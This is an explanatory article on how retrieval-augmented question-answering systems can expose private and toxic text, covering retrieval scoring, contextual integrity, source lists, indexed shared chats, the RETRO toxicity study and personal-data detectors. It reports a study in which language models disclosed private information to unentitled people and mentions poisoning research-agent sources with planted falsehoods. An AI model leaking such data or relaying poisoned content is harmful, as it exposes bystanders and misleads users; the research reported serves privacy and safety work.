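# Toxic and private content in question answering that retrieves from external text

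## How these systems work and where exposure can occur

A retrieval-augmented question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language, searches a body of text (its corpus) for relevant material, and has a language model write an answer from what the search returns. The corpus may be the open web, an encyclopaedia, a firm's manuals or a clinic's records, and the operator can replace it without retraining the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

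Because the system draws on the corpus to answer questions, it can repeat private or toxic text from it, such as somebody's diagnosis or a racist tirade. An exposure occurs when the system passes such text to a person who should not have been given it. This can happen even when every component works as designed.

Most of these systems have two parts. A retriever ranks short pieces of text, called passages, by how well they match the question, and a language model, called the reader, writes the answer from the best few. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) credits DrQA, a 2017 system that answered questions from Wikipedia, with popularizing this design.

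### Two questions to a small corpus

Suppose a town library builds such a system from five short documents: a guide to the building's heating, a page of opening hours, the timetable of evening classes, the staff phone list, and a post from a local forum. The post contains abuse aimed at the people who attend the evening language class, most of them recent immigrants. A staff member saved it while gathering comments about the classes.

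Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) enough for question answering, though they see no general rule. The cutting matters for exposure because the reader receives whole passages. In the survey's worked procedure, the system also stores with each passage the text of the next one. If the phone list came right after the heating guide in a staff handbook, a match on the guide would deliver the list too, even though nothing in the list had matched.

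An encoder, itself a neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An index stores the embeddings for fast search. When a question *q* arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding as well. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), whose method Lewis and colleagues adopted, scores each passage *p* by the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

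$$s(q,p)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)=\sum_i E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

The retriever returns the *k* passages in the corpus *C* with the highest scores, known as the top-k:

$$Z_k(q)=\underset{Z\subseteq C,\ |Z|=k}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{p\in Z}s(q,p)$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones to keep the arithmetic simple. They stand roughly for heating, contact details and classes. One person asks the library's system whom to ring if the heating fails on a Sunday, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Another asks what people think of the evening language class, and that question's embedding is (0, 0.1, 0.9).

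| Passage | Embedding | Score, heating question | Score, class question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating guide | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Staff phone list | (0.3, 0.9, 0) | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Opening hours | (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Class timetable | (0, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Forum post | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.82 |

With *k* = 2, the system retrieves the guide and the phone list for the heating question. For the class question, it ranks the forum post ahead of the timetable. Both are good retrieval results, because the list contains the number to call and the post is the only document that gives an opinion of the class. But the formula doesn't account for who is asking or whether a passage is fit to show. If anything, a better retriever makes this problem worse. Lewis and colleagues started from a retriever already trained to find passages containing the answer, which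 for the heating question is somebody's mobile number.

The rule also returns *k* passages even when they match the question poorly. At *k* = 5, a question about the heating would send the abusive post to the reader. Builders have a reason to raise *k*, because in one of the two variants that Lewis and colleagues tested, accuracy on open questions rose steadily as the retriever returned more passages.

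The system next assembles the reader's input. The simplest method is to join the passages end to end and add the question after them, usually with some instructions. This is also the only method available to a builder who rents a model and can send it only text. The phone list isn't marked as staff-only in this input unless somebody has added a label. The reader then writes the answer. According to the guide, people should call the duty caretaker, and the list includes the caretaker's name and number, so a competent answer combines them. In an answer about the language class, the reader might quote the post, including its slurs. It might instead write that some residents feel the class attracts the wrong sort of person, which contains no offensive word but presents one person's abuse as local opinion.

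Some recent systems do not use an index. In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search raw text with shell commands, which are typed instructions that can find a string in a set of files. Its average score over eight question-answering benchmarks was 0.52, against 0.49 for the best system that used an index. This method affects exposure because an exact search for a surname can return any line that contains it, and the model can use the results of one search to write the next. GrepSeek issued between two and four commands for a typical question. Capping the size of one top-k list therefore does not limit how much of the corpus such a model sees.

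### What makes an answer an exposure

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a caretaker's phone number or a diagnosis. It is private when the norms of its setting reserve it for certain people. Confidential information is information that its holders have agreed, or are obliged, to keep within a group. It need not be about a person, and can be something like a sealed bid for repairing a library roof. Toxic content is hateful, abusive or threatening text, while harmful content is text that helps someone do harm. Text is often one without the other, as with an abusive forum post that contains no instructions or a politely worded recipe for a poison.

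None of these labels alone is enough to tell whether an answer is an exposure. It is right to give the caretaker's number to the duty librarian on a freezing Sunday, but giving it to a stranger who asks through the library's website is a breach. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy explains the difference. It holds that gathering and passing on information must fit the norms of the context the information belongs to. Nissenbaum (2004) developed this account in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to address surveillance in public places, which older theories handled badly.

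Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such a norm with five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on. That condition can be consent, a legal duty or a promise of confidence. In the library's two cases, the subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient and the condition differ, because the caretaker gave the number to colleagues for emergencies. On this view, people can share information without losing privacy, as when a patient tells a doctor about a symptom. Medical confidentiality matters partly because, without it, frightened patients would lie to their doctors or stay away.

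Court records show how a change of medium can alter a flow. Nissenbaum argues that a record anybody can call up at home is in a different position from one that took a trip to the courthouse to read. She rejects the defence that the record is public in either place, because the comparison has to cover all five parameters. Loading a document into a corpus has a similar effect. The library's phone list used to hang in the staff room, so only people who could enter that room could read it. The index keeps the names and numbers but not that limit on access. The sender changes too. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy Conductor* that when a system searches an organisation's own documents, the sender is always the document store.

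Sorting text into sensitive and ordinary types, as much data-protection law does, may not be enough to prevent exposure. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) conclude that AI inference has weakened any scheme that relies on type alone. They would still keep type as one parameter, and they doubt the more sweeping claims about what AI can infer from small amounts of data.

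The harder objection to contextual integrity is practical, because applying it requires knowing the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls the theory a distant ideal, since laws do not always match the norms people live by and surveys of users' preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. Thornton and colleagues give the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which may constrain who can open a clinical record but does not necessarily specify which nurse in a clinic may open which patient's record. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default but acknowledges the worry that they may simply suit the powerful.

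Leaving the judgement to a language model does not solve this problem. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had models play two people in conversation, one holding private information and one seeking it. The holders shared the information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it. The study simulated conversations rather than document search, but a reader model with the phone list in its input is in much the same position.

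Whether a system should show toxic text also depends on context, though less often. For example, a moderator who asks the library's system for abusive posts about its classes so that they can report them should get the full posts.

### Retrieved text and memorised text

The reader can also draw on information it absorbed in training. Lewis and colleagues call this information parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They call the index non-parametric memory, and answers draw on both. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The system may therefore still reveal a fact about a person after an operator deletes the passage that contains it.

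When the corpus covers a question, it has most of the influence on the answer. Lewis and colleagues took 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each post, switching between Wikipedia indexes from the two dates without changing the model. With the index from the matching year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

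Retrieving from external text mostly helps an operator who must take down a phone list, because the corpus is ordinary text that a person can read, edit or delete. A log of the passages used for each answer shows which document the answer came from. Text memorized in a model's parameters can't be traced or edited this way.

The drawback of retrieval is that it reproduces source text exactly. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have worried too much about models reciting their training data. They read the evidence as showing that text that appeared fewer than four times in a model's initial training poses no significant privacy risk, and that extracting a passage word for word usually takes a good deal of repetition. They are more concerned about later training on small datasets, where the model goes over the same examples many times. Retrieval doesn't depend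 on repetition. The caretaker's number appears only once in the library's corpus, but when the phone list is in the top-k, the reader receives the full number.

Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and only 2.0% with the risks of agents, which are systems that retrieve documents and act on them with little supervision.

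### The open web and an organisation's own files

When a system searches the open web, the person whose privacy is at risk is usually a bystander who has never used the system and will not learn that anyone asked. Anyone can be the one asking, and Mireshghallah and Li pair bystanders with malicious users in this setting. In their example, a commercial research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. Home addresses pose a similar risk, as does anything else that is public in one obscure place and becomes useful to a stalker once a system has gathered it.

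In the public demonstration of the search agent *T-Search* (2026), the web component passes on only the five snippets that a commercial search engine returns for each query, so it exposes nothing that the engine would not show for the same queries. This defence is only partial because it does not address aggregation, a concern that *T-Search* acknowledges. The agent saves its user the work of thinking up queries and combining the results.

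Inside an organisation, the people at risk are colleagues, patients or clients, and sometimes the organisation itself is at risk, for instance if a sealed bid leaks. The person asking has a known identity and role and generally means well, but Thornton and colleagues describe two ways private data can still be exposed. The system may retrieve everything relevant to a question instead of only what the requester is allowed to see, or a requester doing legitimate work may reach data outside their role. For example, an accounts clerk who asks why a payment to an employee stopped may learn about the employee's psychiatric leave without seeking it. The operator has the advantage of knowing who is asking, so it can use file permissions to limit what the retriever returns.

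Toxic text on the web comes from strangers, and the people it harms include users who asked innocent questions. An organisation's files contain less of it, but a harassment complaint has to quote the harassment, and a system that searches the personnel folder can show that quotation to anyone who asks about office culture.

The library awkwardly combines internal files with anonymous public users, as does any customer help desk connected to a company's internal pages. Such a help desk exposes information about employees to strangers, and its operator can't use job titles to tell those strangers apart.

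### Who answers for the corpus

The researchers who build these systems seldom know where others will use them. Lewis and colleagues tested theirs on Wikipedia and suggested that giving it a medical index instead could benefit society. *LocalRQA* (2024) presents a toolkit for building such systems, demonstrates it on the documentation of two companies, and notes that it could be misused because it accepts any kind of data. *Unified Multimodal Interleaved Document Representation for Retrieval* (2024) states that current retrieval techniques, including its own, do not address the retrieval of undesirable content.

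*Social Commonsense-Guided Search Query Generation for Open-Domain Knowledge-Powered Conversations* (Reddy, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that searches the internet during a conversation. Its ethics statement says that such systems need to filter retrieved content for hate speech, discrimination and harassment, protect privacy through anonymisation and encryption, and check the credibility of their sources. The list is sensible, but the privacy item covers what users type into the chat and leaves out the people described in the retrieved pages. The paper also reports no results for these safeguards. Its experiments rated search queries on qualities such as relevance and specificity, and replies on engagement, coherence and informativeness, but did not measure toxicity.

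Salemi and colleagues recommend that whoever deploys GrepSeek use sandboxing (running the model where its commands cannot reach other systems), access control, restrictions on commands, and auditing. They leave the corpus's licensing, privacy and usage requirements to downstream users. *CORAL* (2026), which presents a multilingual retrieval system, likewise states that deployments should comply with privacy law, control access, retrieve no private data without authorisation, and honour deletion requests. *T-Search* describes its intended deployment as restricted to the operator's own corpus.

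There is a case for leaving judgments about propriety to the deployer. If propriety depends on who is asking and on what terms the information was given, the builders of a general tool cannot judge it, but the deployer can at least find out. A library, for example, knows that its phone list was for staff. But the deployer can act on that knowledge only if the tool allows it. A retriever that accepts only a question cannot take account of who asked it, and if an index does not record where each passage came from, the deployer has to guess which passages to delete. Builders make these design choices long before anyone deploys the tool, so they remain partly responsible even if an ethics statement leaves the matter to deployers.

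*The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a less common case, in which the developers of a search system also ran it and knew its corpus, a large collection of web text assembled for training language models. They warned that the tool could display personal and harmful material, and that it made it easier to gather information on a topic from many sources than the raw text alone did. They therefore redacted personal data in the results, showed a snippet instead of the whole document, and required users to sign up before seeing the full text.

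## Choosing which sources enter the corpus

People often add documents to a corpus without thinking of it as choosing a source, as the library's staff member did when saving the abusive forum post. An operator can choose sources deliberately by admitting only those on an approved list, or by admitting all except those on a blocked list. With live web search, a search engine selects the sources anew for each question.

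### Approved lists, blocked lists and live search

An approved list keeps out any source that nobody has considered. This makes it the safer default for avoiding private and toxic text, but somebody has to find and read each source, and keep doing so as people's questions change. A blocked list takes less work to start because the operator names only the sites it already distrusts, but it lets in everything else, including sites created after the operator wrote it.

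Both kinds of list usually apply to whole sites, and the same site can reasonably appear on either. Researchers have long treated Wikipedia as a safe default corpus, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, include it among eight sites that an operator might block, along with Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. They worry that anyone can edit it to plant an advertisement or a falsehood, which an encyclopaedia's polite tone does not prevent. That tone matters much more to an operator who mainly wants to avoid slurs. It makes sense to decide what a list is for before choosing which sites to put on it.

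With live search, the operator's corpus is in effect whatever the search engine has indexed. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to three open-source deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. The eight sites supplied 16.7% of the pages retrieved by Co-STORM, 18.7% of those retrieved by STORM and 23.4% of those retrieved by OmniThink. These shares are probably high for the web as a whole, because the researchers chose topics on which people tend to seek advice from other users, such as cancelling a cable subscription.

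For two commercial agents, the researchers could see only the pages cited in the final reports. The eight sites accounted for 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. A builder who rents such a product therefore adopts its rules for choosing sources, which the builder did not write and can observe only in part.

Nobody can read a live corpus in advance, because the agent writes its own search queries, which differ from one run to the next, and the search engine changes its rankings. But an operator can sample it with trial questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the same pages kept returning for related questions. In one case, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A few dozen trial questions would find many of these recurring pages, and somebody could read them. Trial questions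 are much less likely to find a page that comes up only once, such as one with an old comment containing someone's home address.

### Private conversations in public search results

Private text can reach a search engine without its writer noticing. On the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, Reddit users discovered that a simple Google search brought up conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* puts the number at 200 or more. Some contained résumés with names, contact details and work histories. Others dealt with healthcare or appeared to include transcripts of private exchanges. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, also mentions reports of home addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

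The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* refers to thousands of conversations. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026), the number of affected users is unknown, and some of the conversations were only weeks old.

Claude conversations are private by default. If a user presses the share button, the software saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, which anyone can open without logging in. Users typically send this address to one person or a small group. According to Anthropic in Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), search engines can find the address only after someone posts it where search engines can see it, such as on a forum. The person who posts it may not be the one who wrote the conversation. TechSpot points out that Claude told users "anyone with the link"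 could view a shared chat but did not clearly warn them about search engines. A user who sends a friend a résumé for comments has a definite idea of who will read it, but the web address does not record the intended readers.

Website owners commonly use robots.txt files and noindex instructions to keep pages out of search results, but the two can conflict. In robots.txt, owners ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, not to fetch certain addresses. With a noindex instruction, which is sent along with a page, they ask search engines to leave that page out of their results. A crawler has to fetch the page to read the noindex instruction. If it skips the page because of robots.txt, the search engine may still list the address after finding it on another site.

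Southern (2026) checked the shared pages for *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* and found this arrangement. The Decoder reports that the noindex instruction was apparently missing. Both could be right if Anthropic changed the pages between the two checks. Anthropic's spokesman had already said during an earlier episode of the same kind, covered in MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, that the company actively blocked search engines from crawling its site. OpenAI and xAI have had the same problem, and according to Nolan, almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations reached Google.

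The people who found the Claude chats used ordinary search engines, so the incident does not show how often a question-answering system repeated them. But a system that searched the live web that weekend drew on the same results. If Google held only the addresses, a system that reads search snippets would have retrieved little of the chats, while one that opens each result could have retrieved a whole conversation. The blocked list of eight sites would not have kept the chats out, because Claude's site is not on it. A list of approved sites probably would have, unless it included a forum and the operator's software followed links that people posted there.

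The conversations soon disappeared from Google, but The Decoder found that they stayed visible longer on Bing and Brave. That Monday afternoon, Axios could still find artifacts (documents and small apps that people make with Claude) in Google's results, including one that described how to conduct a clinical trial. When Nolan wrote, many of the shared links still worked for anyone who had them, and people had already saved and passed around many of the chats. If an operator had copied the pages into a corpus that weekend, removing them from search results would not have deleted the copies.

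### The RETRO toxicity experiment

*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) measured how much less toxic the output becomes when an operator keeps toxic sources out of the corpus. The tests used RETRO, a 2022 language model design that retrieves text as it writes, both during training and afterwards. RETRO divides text into 64-token chunks and uses the latest chunk to look up similar passages. A separate part of the network feeds those passages into the prediction of the next words.

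RETRO's developers had not released a trained model, so Wang and colleagues trained their own. The version in the toxicity test had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For comparison, they trained a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters and no retrieval. Both learned from the same 330 billion tokens of English text, from 15 datasets that included Wikipedia and a large web crawl. The researchers then let RETRO search either this whole collection or Wikipedia alone.

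The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 text openings, some toxic and some not. The team took a random 10,000. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and RETRO searched again after every second token. Perspective API, an automated scorer, gave each continuation *y* a toxicity score *t(y)* between 0 and 1. The two measures, expected maximum toxicity (EMT) and toxicity probability (TP), both depend on the worst of the 25 continuations for each prompt *x* in the set *P*:

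$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\max_{1\le j\le 25}t(y_{x,j})$$

$$\text{TP}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1\le j\le 25}t(y_{x,j})\ge 0.5\right]$$

The first is the average score of the worst continuation. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more, so it overstates how often any single continuation is toxic.

The team also tried a filter that took the *N* nearest passages RETRO fetched and kept the two that Perspective scored as least toxic. With *N* = 2, the filter kept both passages, so it had no effect.

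| Model and database | *N* | EMT, all prompts | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, nontoxic prompts | TP, all prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no retrieval | – | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 5 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 39% | 77% | 29% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 10 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 39% | 76% | 29% |
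| RETRO, Wikipedia | 2 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 35% | 73% | 25% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 5 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 35% | 71% | 26% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 10 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 35% | 71% | 26% |

When RETRO used its training corpus as the database, its output was slightly more toxic than that of the model without retrieval. The retrieved passages had an average toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the generated text. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxic prompts lead RETRO to retrieve toxic passages, which make the continuation more toxic. The table only partly supports this. Expected maximum toxicity rose more on toxic prompts than on the others (by 0.02 compared with 0.01), but toxicity probability rose by two or three points on both.

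Wikipedia passages averaged 0.132, and retrieving from them lowered toxicity probability to 35%, two points below the model without retrieval. A comparison with RETRO's own 39% or 40% may be fairer, because only the database changed, but even then the gain is only four or five points. With Wikipedia retrieval, more than 70% of the toxic prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation. Much of the toxicity evidently came from the prompt and from what the model had learned in training, and an operator cannot change either by choosing sources.

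The filter had even less effect. Choosing from ten passages instead of two lowered toxicity probability from 40% to 39% with the training corpus and made no difference overall with Wikipedia. The test favoured the filter, because the same scorer selected the passages and graded the output, so this is a poor result. Wang and colleagues suspect that lower-ranked passages had little influence on the model's output because they resembled the prompt less.

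These results concern text continuation, not question answering. A model that continues an insulting sentence with more insults is doing what it was trained to do. A question-answering reader receives a question, usually with instructions, and current readers have generally also been trained against abusive language, which would reduce the passages' effect on toxicity. But a reader's task is to relay what the passages say, so they could affect its output more than they did RETRO's. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of database can raise or lower toxicity, but it doesn't show by how much in a current system.

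### A mostly good corpus can return mostly poor documents

Few operators can replace a mixed corpus with a uniformly clean one. They are more likely to add good documents and hope that these crowd out the rest. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) reports evidence against this hope.

Yu and colleagues sorted 2,000 Wikipedia documents into three quality tiers by BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in meaning. One of their test corpora was 60% high-quality, 20% medium and 20% low, but the documents the retriever returned from it were 6% high-quality, 21% medium and 73% low. They describe this as a twelvefold difference (73 to 6). But the corpus held three times as many high-quality documents as low-quality ones, so the retriever was about 36 times as likely to return a given low-quality document as a given high-quality one.

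The researchers' explanation is that low-quality documents use simple and very certain language, whose embeddings lie closer to those of users' questions. This is plausible, because someone who asks whether a supplement is safe uses words more like those of a page that declares it completely safe than those of a review that sets out doses and exceptions. The pattern also held with a second embedding model. However, the tiers rest on a similarity score, so the result may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the documents. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same documents in plainer and more confident language and run the retriever again.

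The experiment measured quality in this sense, not toxicity or privacy, but it shows that the make-up of a corpus can be a poor guide to what the reader receives. If 1% of the documents are abusive, the share of retrieved passages that are abusive may be different. An angry post, for example, may well be worded more like people's questions than an official report is. Operators would learn more by running likely questions through the retriever and reading what comes back than by taking an inventory of the corpus.

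Yu and colleagues also tested whether filtering after retrieval could make up for a bad corpus. They planted misleading statements in 10%, 30% or 50% of the documents, applied several filters to the retrieved documents, and had another model judge how often the answers were dangerous. The differences in danger rate were small, mostly around 0.05 or less. With 30% of documents affected, the rate was 0.147 without a filter, 0.150 with a source-based filter, and 0.117 with a filter that combined several checks.

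These numbers are weaker evidence against filtering than they seem. One of the filters was an oracle, meaning the researchers told it which documents contained the planted statements. At the 10% level, the danger rate was 0.143 with the oracle and 0.093 with no filter. Removing every misleading document should not make answers more dangerous, so much of the variation is probably noise. The danger rate without a filter also did not rise steadily as the researchers planted more statements, so there was little measurable harm for any filter to prevent.

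The reader in these tests had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might react differently to both the statements and the filters. The judge was also a small model, and it overestimated danger by a factor of 2.8 compared with human raters, often because it marked down answers that merely discussed a risk. Neither problem affects the 6% figure, which depends only on the retriever and the documents. However, the researchers assembled the corpus from 2,000 encyclopaedia articles. A company's files differ from these in length, style and subject, and the bias there could be stronger or absent.

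### What a narrow corpus leaves out

Admitting fewer sources is the obvious response if good documents do not reliably displace bad ones and filtering after retrieval is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by blocking their eight sites in Co-STORM and running all 176 questions again. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent did not search further to replace the blocked pages. Its reports were slightly shorter and cited an average of 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The average score from an automated grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5.

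That looks like a small loss, but Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. The grader's marks mostly reflect how well the model writes, and their measure of source diversity, which fell from 0.604 to 0.585, does not fully capture the difference between a first-person account and an official page. They also note that blocking removes real community expertise along with the unwanted text, and can miss open-posting sites that are not on the list. They did not test blocking on OmniThink, which could lose the most because it retrieves only 5.9 pages per question and relies most on these sites.

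The RETRO study also gives a rough indication of how much accuracy is lost with a smaller corpus. Wang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. RETRO's accuracy was 0.248 when it retrieved from the full training corpus and 0.242 when it retrieved from Wikipedia alone, compared with 0.234 for GPT without retrieval. But many of the questions depend on logic or wording, where retrieval doesn't help, so TruthfulQA is not a sensitive test of what a smaller corpus lacks.

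None of these measures would detect a missing topic, dialect or viewpoint. Suppose the library admits only its own pages and the town council's website. This excludes the abusive post along with the rest of the forum, including perhaps the only note that the side entrance with the ramp is locked during evening classes. Approved lists tend to favour organisations that have editors and a house style, so they contain little text in the dialects that people use among themselves. The system may then find no good match for a question that uses a local name for a street or an illness. The council's site describes the language class from its provider's point of view, while students are more likely to discuss it on the forum, so excluding the forum may leave out their views.

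A gap in the corpus does not always show up in the answers, because the reader model may answer from what it memorized in training, as Lewis and colleagues' system sometimes did. An operator who narrows a corpus to gain control can therefore end up with more answers based on text that the operator did not choose and cannot inspect.

A short approved list makes most sense where the questions are predictable, as with a staff system that covers leave, equipment and building rules. The operator of a public system that gets a wide range of questions can set rules by subject instead of accepting or rejecting whole sites. For example, it can use a forum for restaurant tips but not for drug doses. It can also have someone read a few useful threads and admit only those. That takes staff time, so beyond a few hundred pages most operators will depend on automatic filters.

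## Removing personal data and toxic text before indexing

An automatic filter has to find the sensitive text in a passage and remove it without damaging the rest. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Low recall leaves private text in the corpus, while low precision means the filter removes words that people need, such as a date wrongly flagged as a birthday.

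### Finding names and numbers

The simplest detectors match patterns. An email address has an @ sign in the middle, and the last digit of a card number must match a sum computed from the others, so a short rule can find either one. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 100% for emails and 95.5% for bank cards with rules like these. Surnames follow no fixed pattern, so most tools also use named-entity recognition, in which a small neural network marks the words that belong to a name, a place or a date. A large language model can also do this from written instructions.

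Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested all three on intensive-care nursing notes in which realistic fake details replace the patients' real ones.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Named-entity model | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| All three together | 98.7% | 56.2% |

The combination flags anything that at least one detector flags. It finds about three more items in every hundred than the language model alone, mostly place names, but nearly half of its flags are wrong. On notes that Burkin held back for the final test, the combination missed 10 of 889 items. A version without the named-entity model missed about 30, but 83% of its flags were correct. These results are good, but the scoring is generous because an item counts as found if a flag overlaps any part of it.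 A half-masked surname therefore counts as found, although readers can often recognise it.

Burkin's language model ran on a single graphics card and took about 0.4 seconds per note, so a million passages of that length would take just under five days. Running it locally avoids uploading private files to another company for cleaning, a disclosure that data agreements often forbid. If any detector crashes, the toolkit returns nothing, so nobody can mistake a failed run for a clean passage. Burkin also had the language model check its own findings, but recall fell by almost 25 points and precision rose by only 3.

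### Why the same tool gets such different scores

Many evaluations use Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, as a baseline. It combines patterns with named-entity recognition. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured its recall at 75% on maths tutoring chats. Its precision was 25% because it often mistook the maths for personal data. Presidio had 13% recall and 15% precision on *PIIBench* (2026), a collection drawn from many datasets.

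The accuracy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, also varies between tests. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reported 62% precision and 63% recall on 100 template-based examples. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reported similar recall for the filter on legal and medical text, but only 25% to 27% precision.

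Part of the spread comes from scoring rules. *PIIBench* gives credit only if the detector marks exactly the right characters and names the right type, while Burkin accepts any overlap. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) scored the Privacy Filter both ways on the same 1,000 records, and its F1 was 0.51 with overlap but 0.17 with exact matching. An operator who plans to mask text should care mostly about overlap, because a mask that covers one extra word does little harm.

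Benchmarks also differ in what they label as personal data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel two public benchmarks. In five categories of one benchmark, the relabeling discarded between 59% and 86% of the original labels. One discarded label marked a code as a passport number, though the sentence only told someone not to forget to bring it. When two other models judged a sample of these disagreements, they chose the new labels about 70% of the time. Hsu and Berlin would have detectors flag anything whose type is clear from the context and leave the choice of what to hide to each application. SPY, a benchmark of legal and medical text, labels personal data only when it concerns the text's author, so a detector that flags a doctor's name would lose precision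 there, even though a hospital would want the name flagged.

Detection also depends on the language of the text and the kind of personal data. The *REDACT* records cover 25 languages, and Vats and colleagues sorted the personal data in them by sensitivity. In the most sensitive group, which includes health, religion, criminal offences and birth dates, Presidio found 7% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of partly written items, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%. The records are synthetic, and reviewers often disagreed with the sensitivity grades, but a gap this large would probably remain after regrading. For a multilingual corpus, the evidence favours a language model over rules.

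None of these figures will transfer reliably to a new corpus. An operator would learn more from labeling a few hundred of its own passages by hand and scoring the candidates on those than from any published table.

### People whom the text does not name

Suppose the library's files contain the sentence "The head of the children's section has been off since her operation." It contains no name or number for a detector to find, yet in a small town it identifies one person and reveals that she had an operation. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

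They argue that recall is a poor measure of anonymity because it gives a birth date the same weight as a gender, so a tool can score well by removing harmless details. Instead, they wrote synthetic transcripts about people with realistic American demographics, ran each through an anonymisation tool, and asked GPT-4.1 to work out who the person was. This attack succeeded if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or guessed enough other details to have more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

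| Text given to the attacker | Identifiers in standard form | Identifiers in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with an anonymisation prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |

Azure's low figures come partly from deleting a lot of harmless text. When the text only implied personal details, the average tool barely reduced the risk. The absolute rates probably overstate the risk for ordinary people, because Krčo and colleagues chose only records that were easy to single out. That selection has less effect on comparisons between tools.

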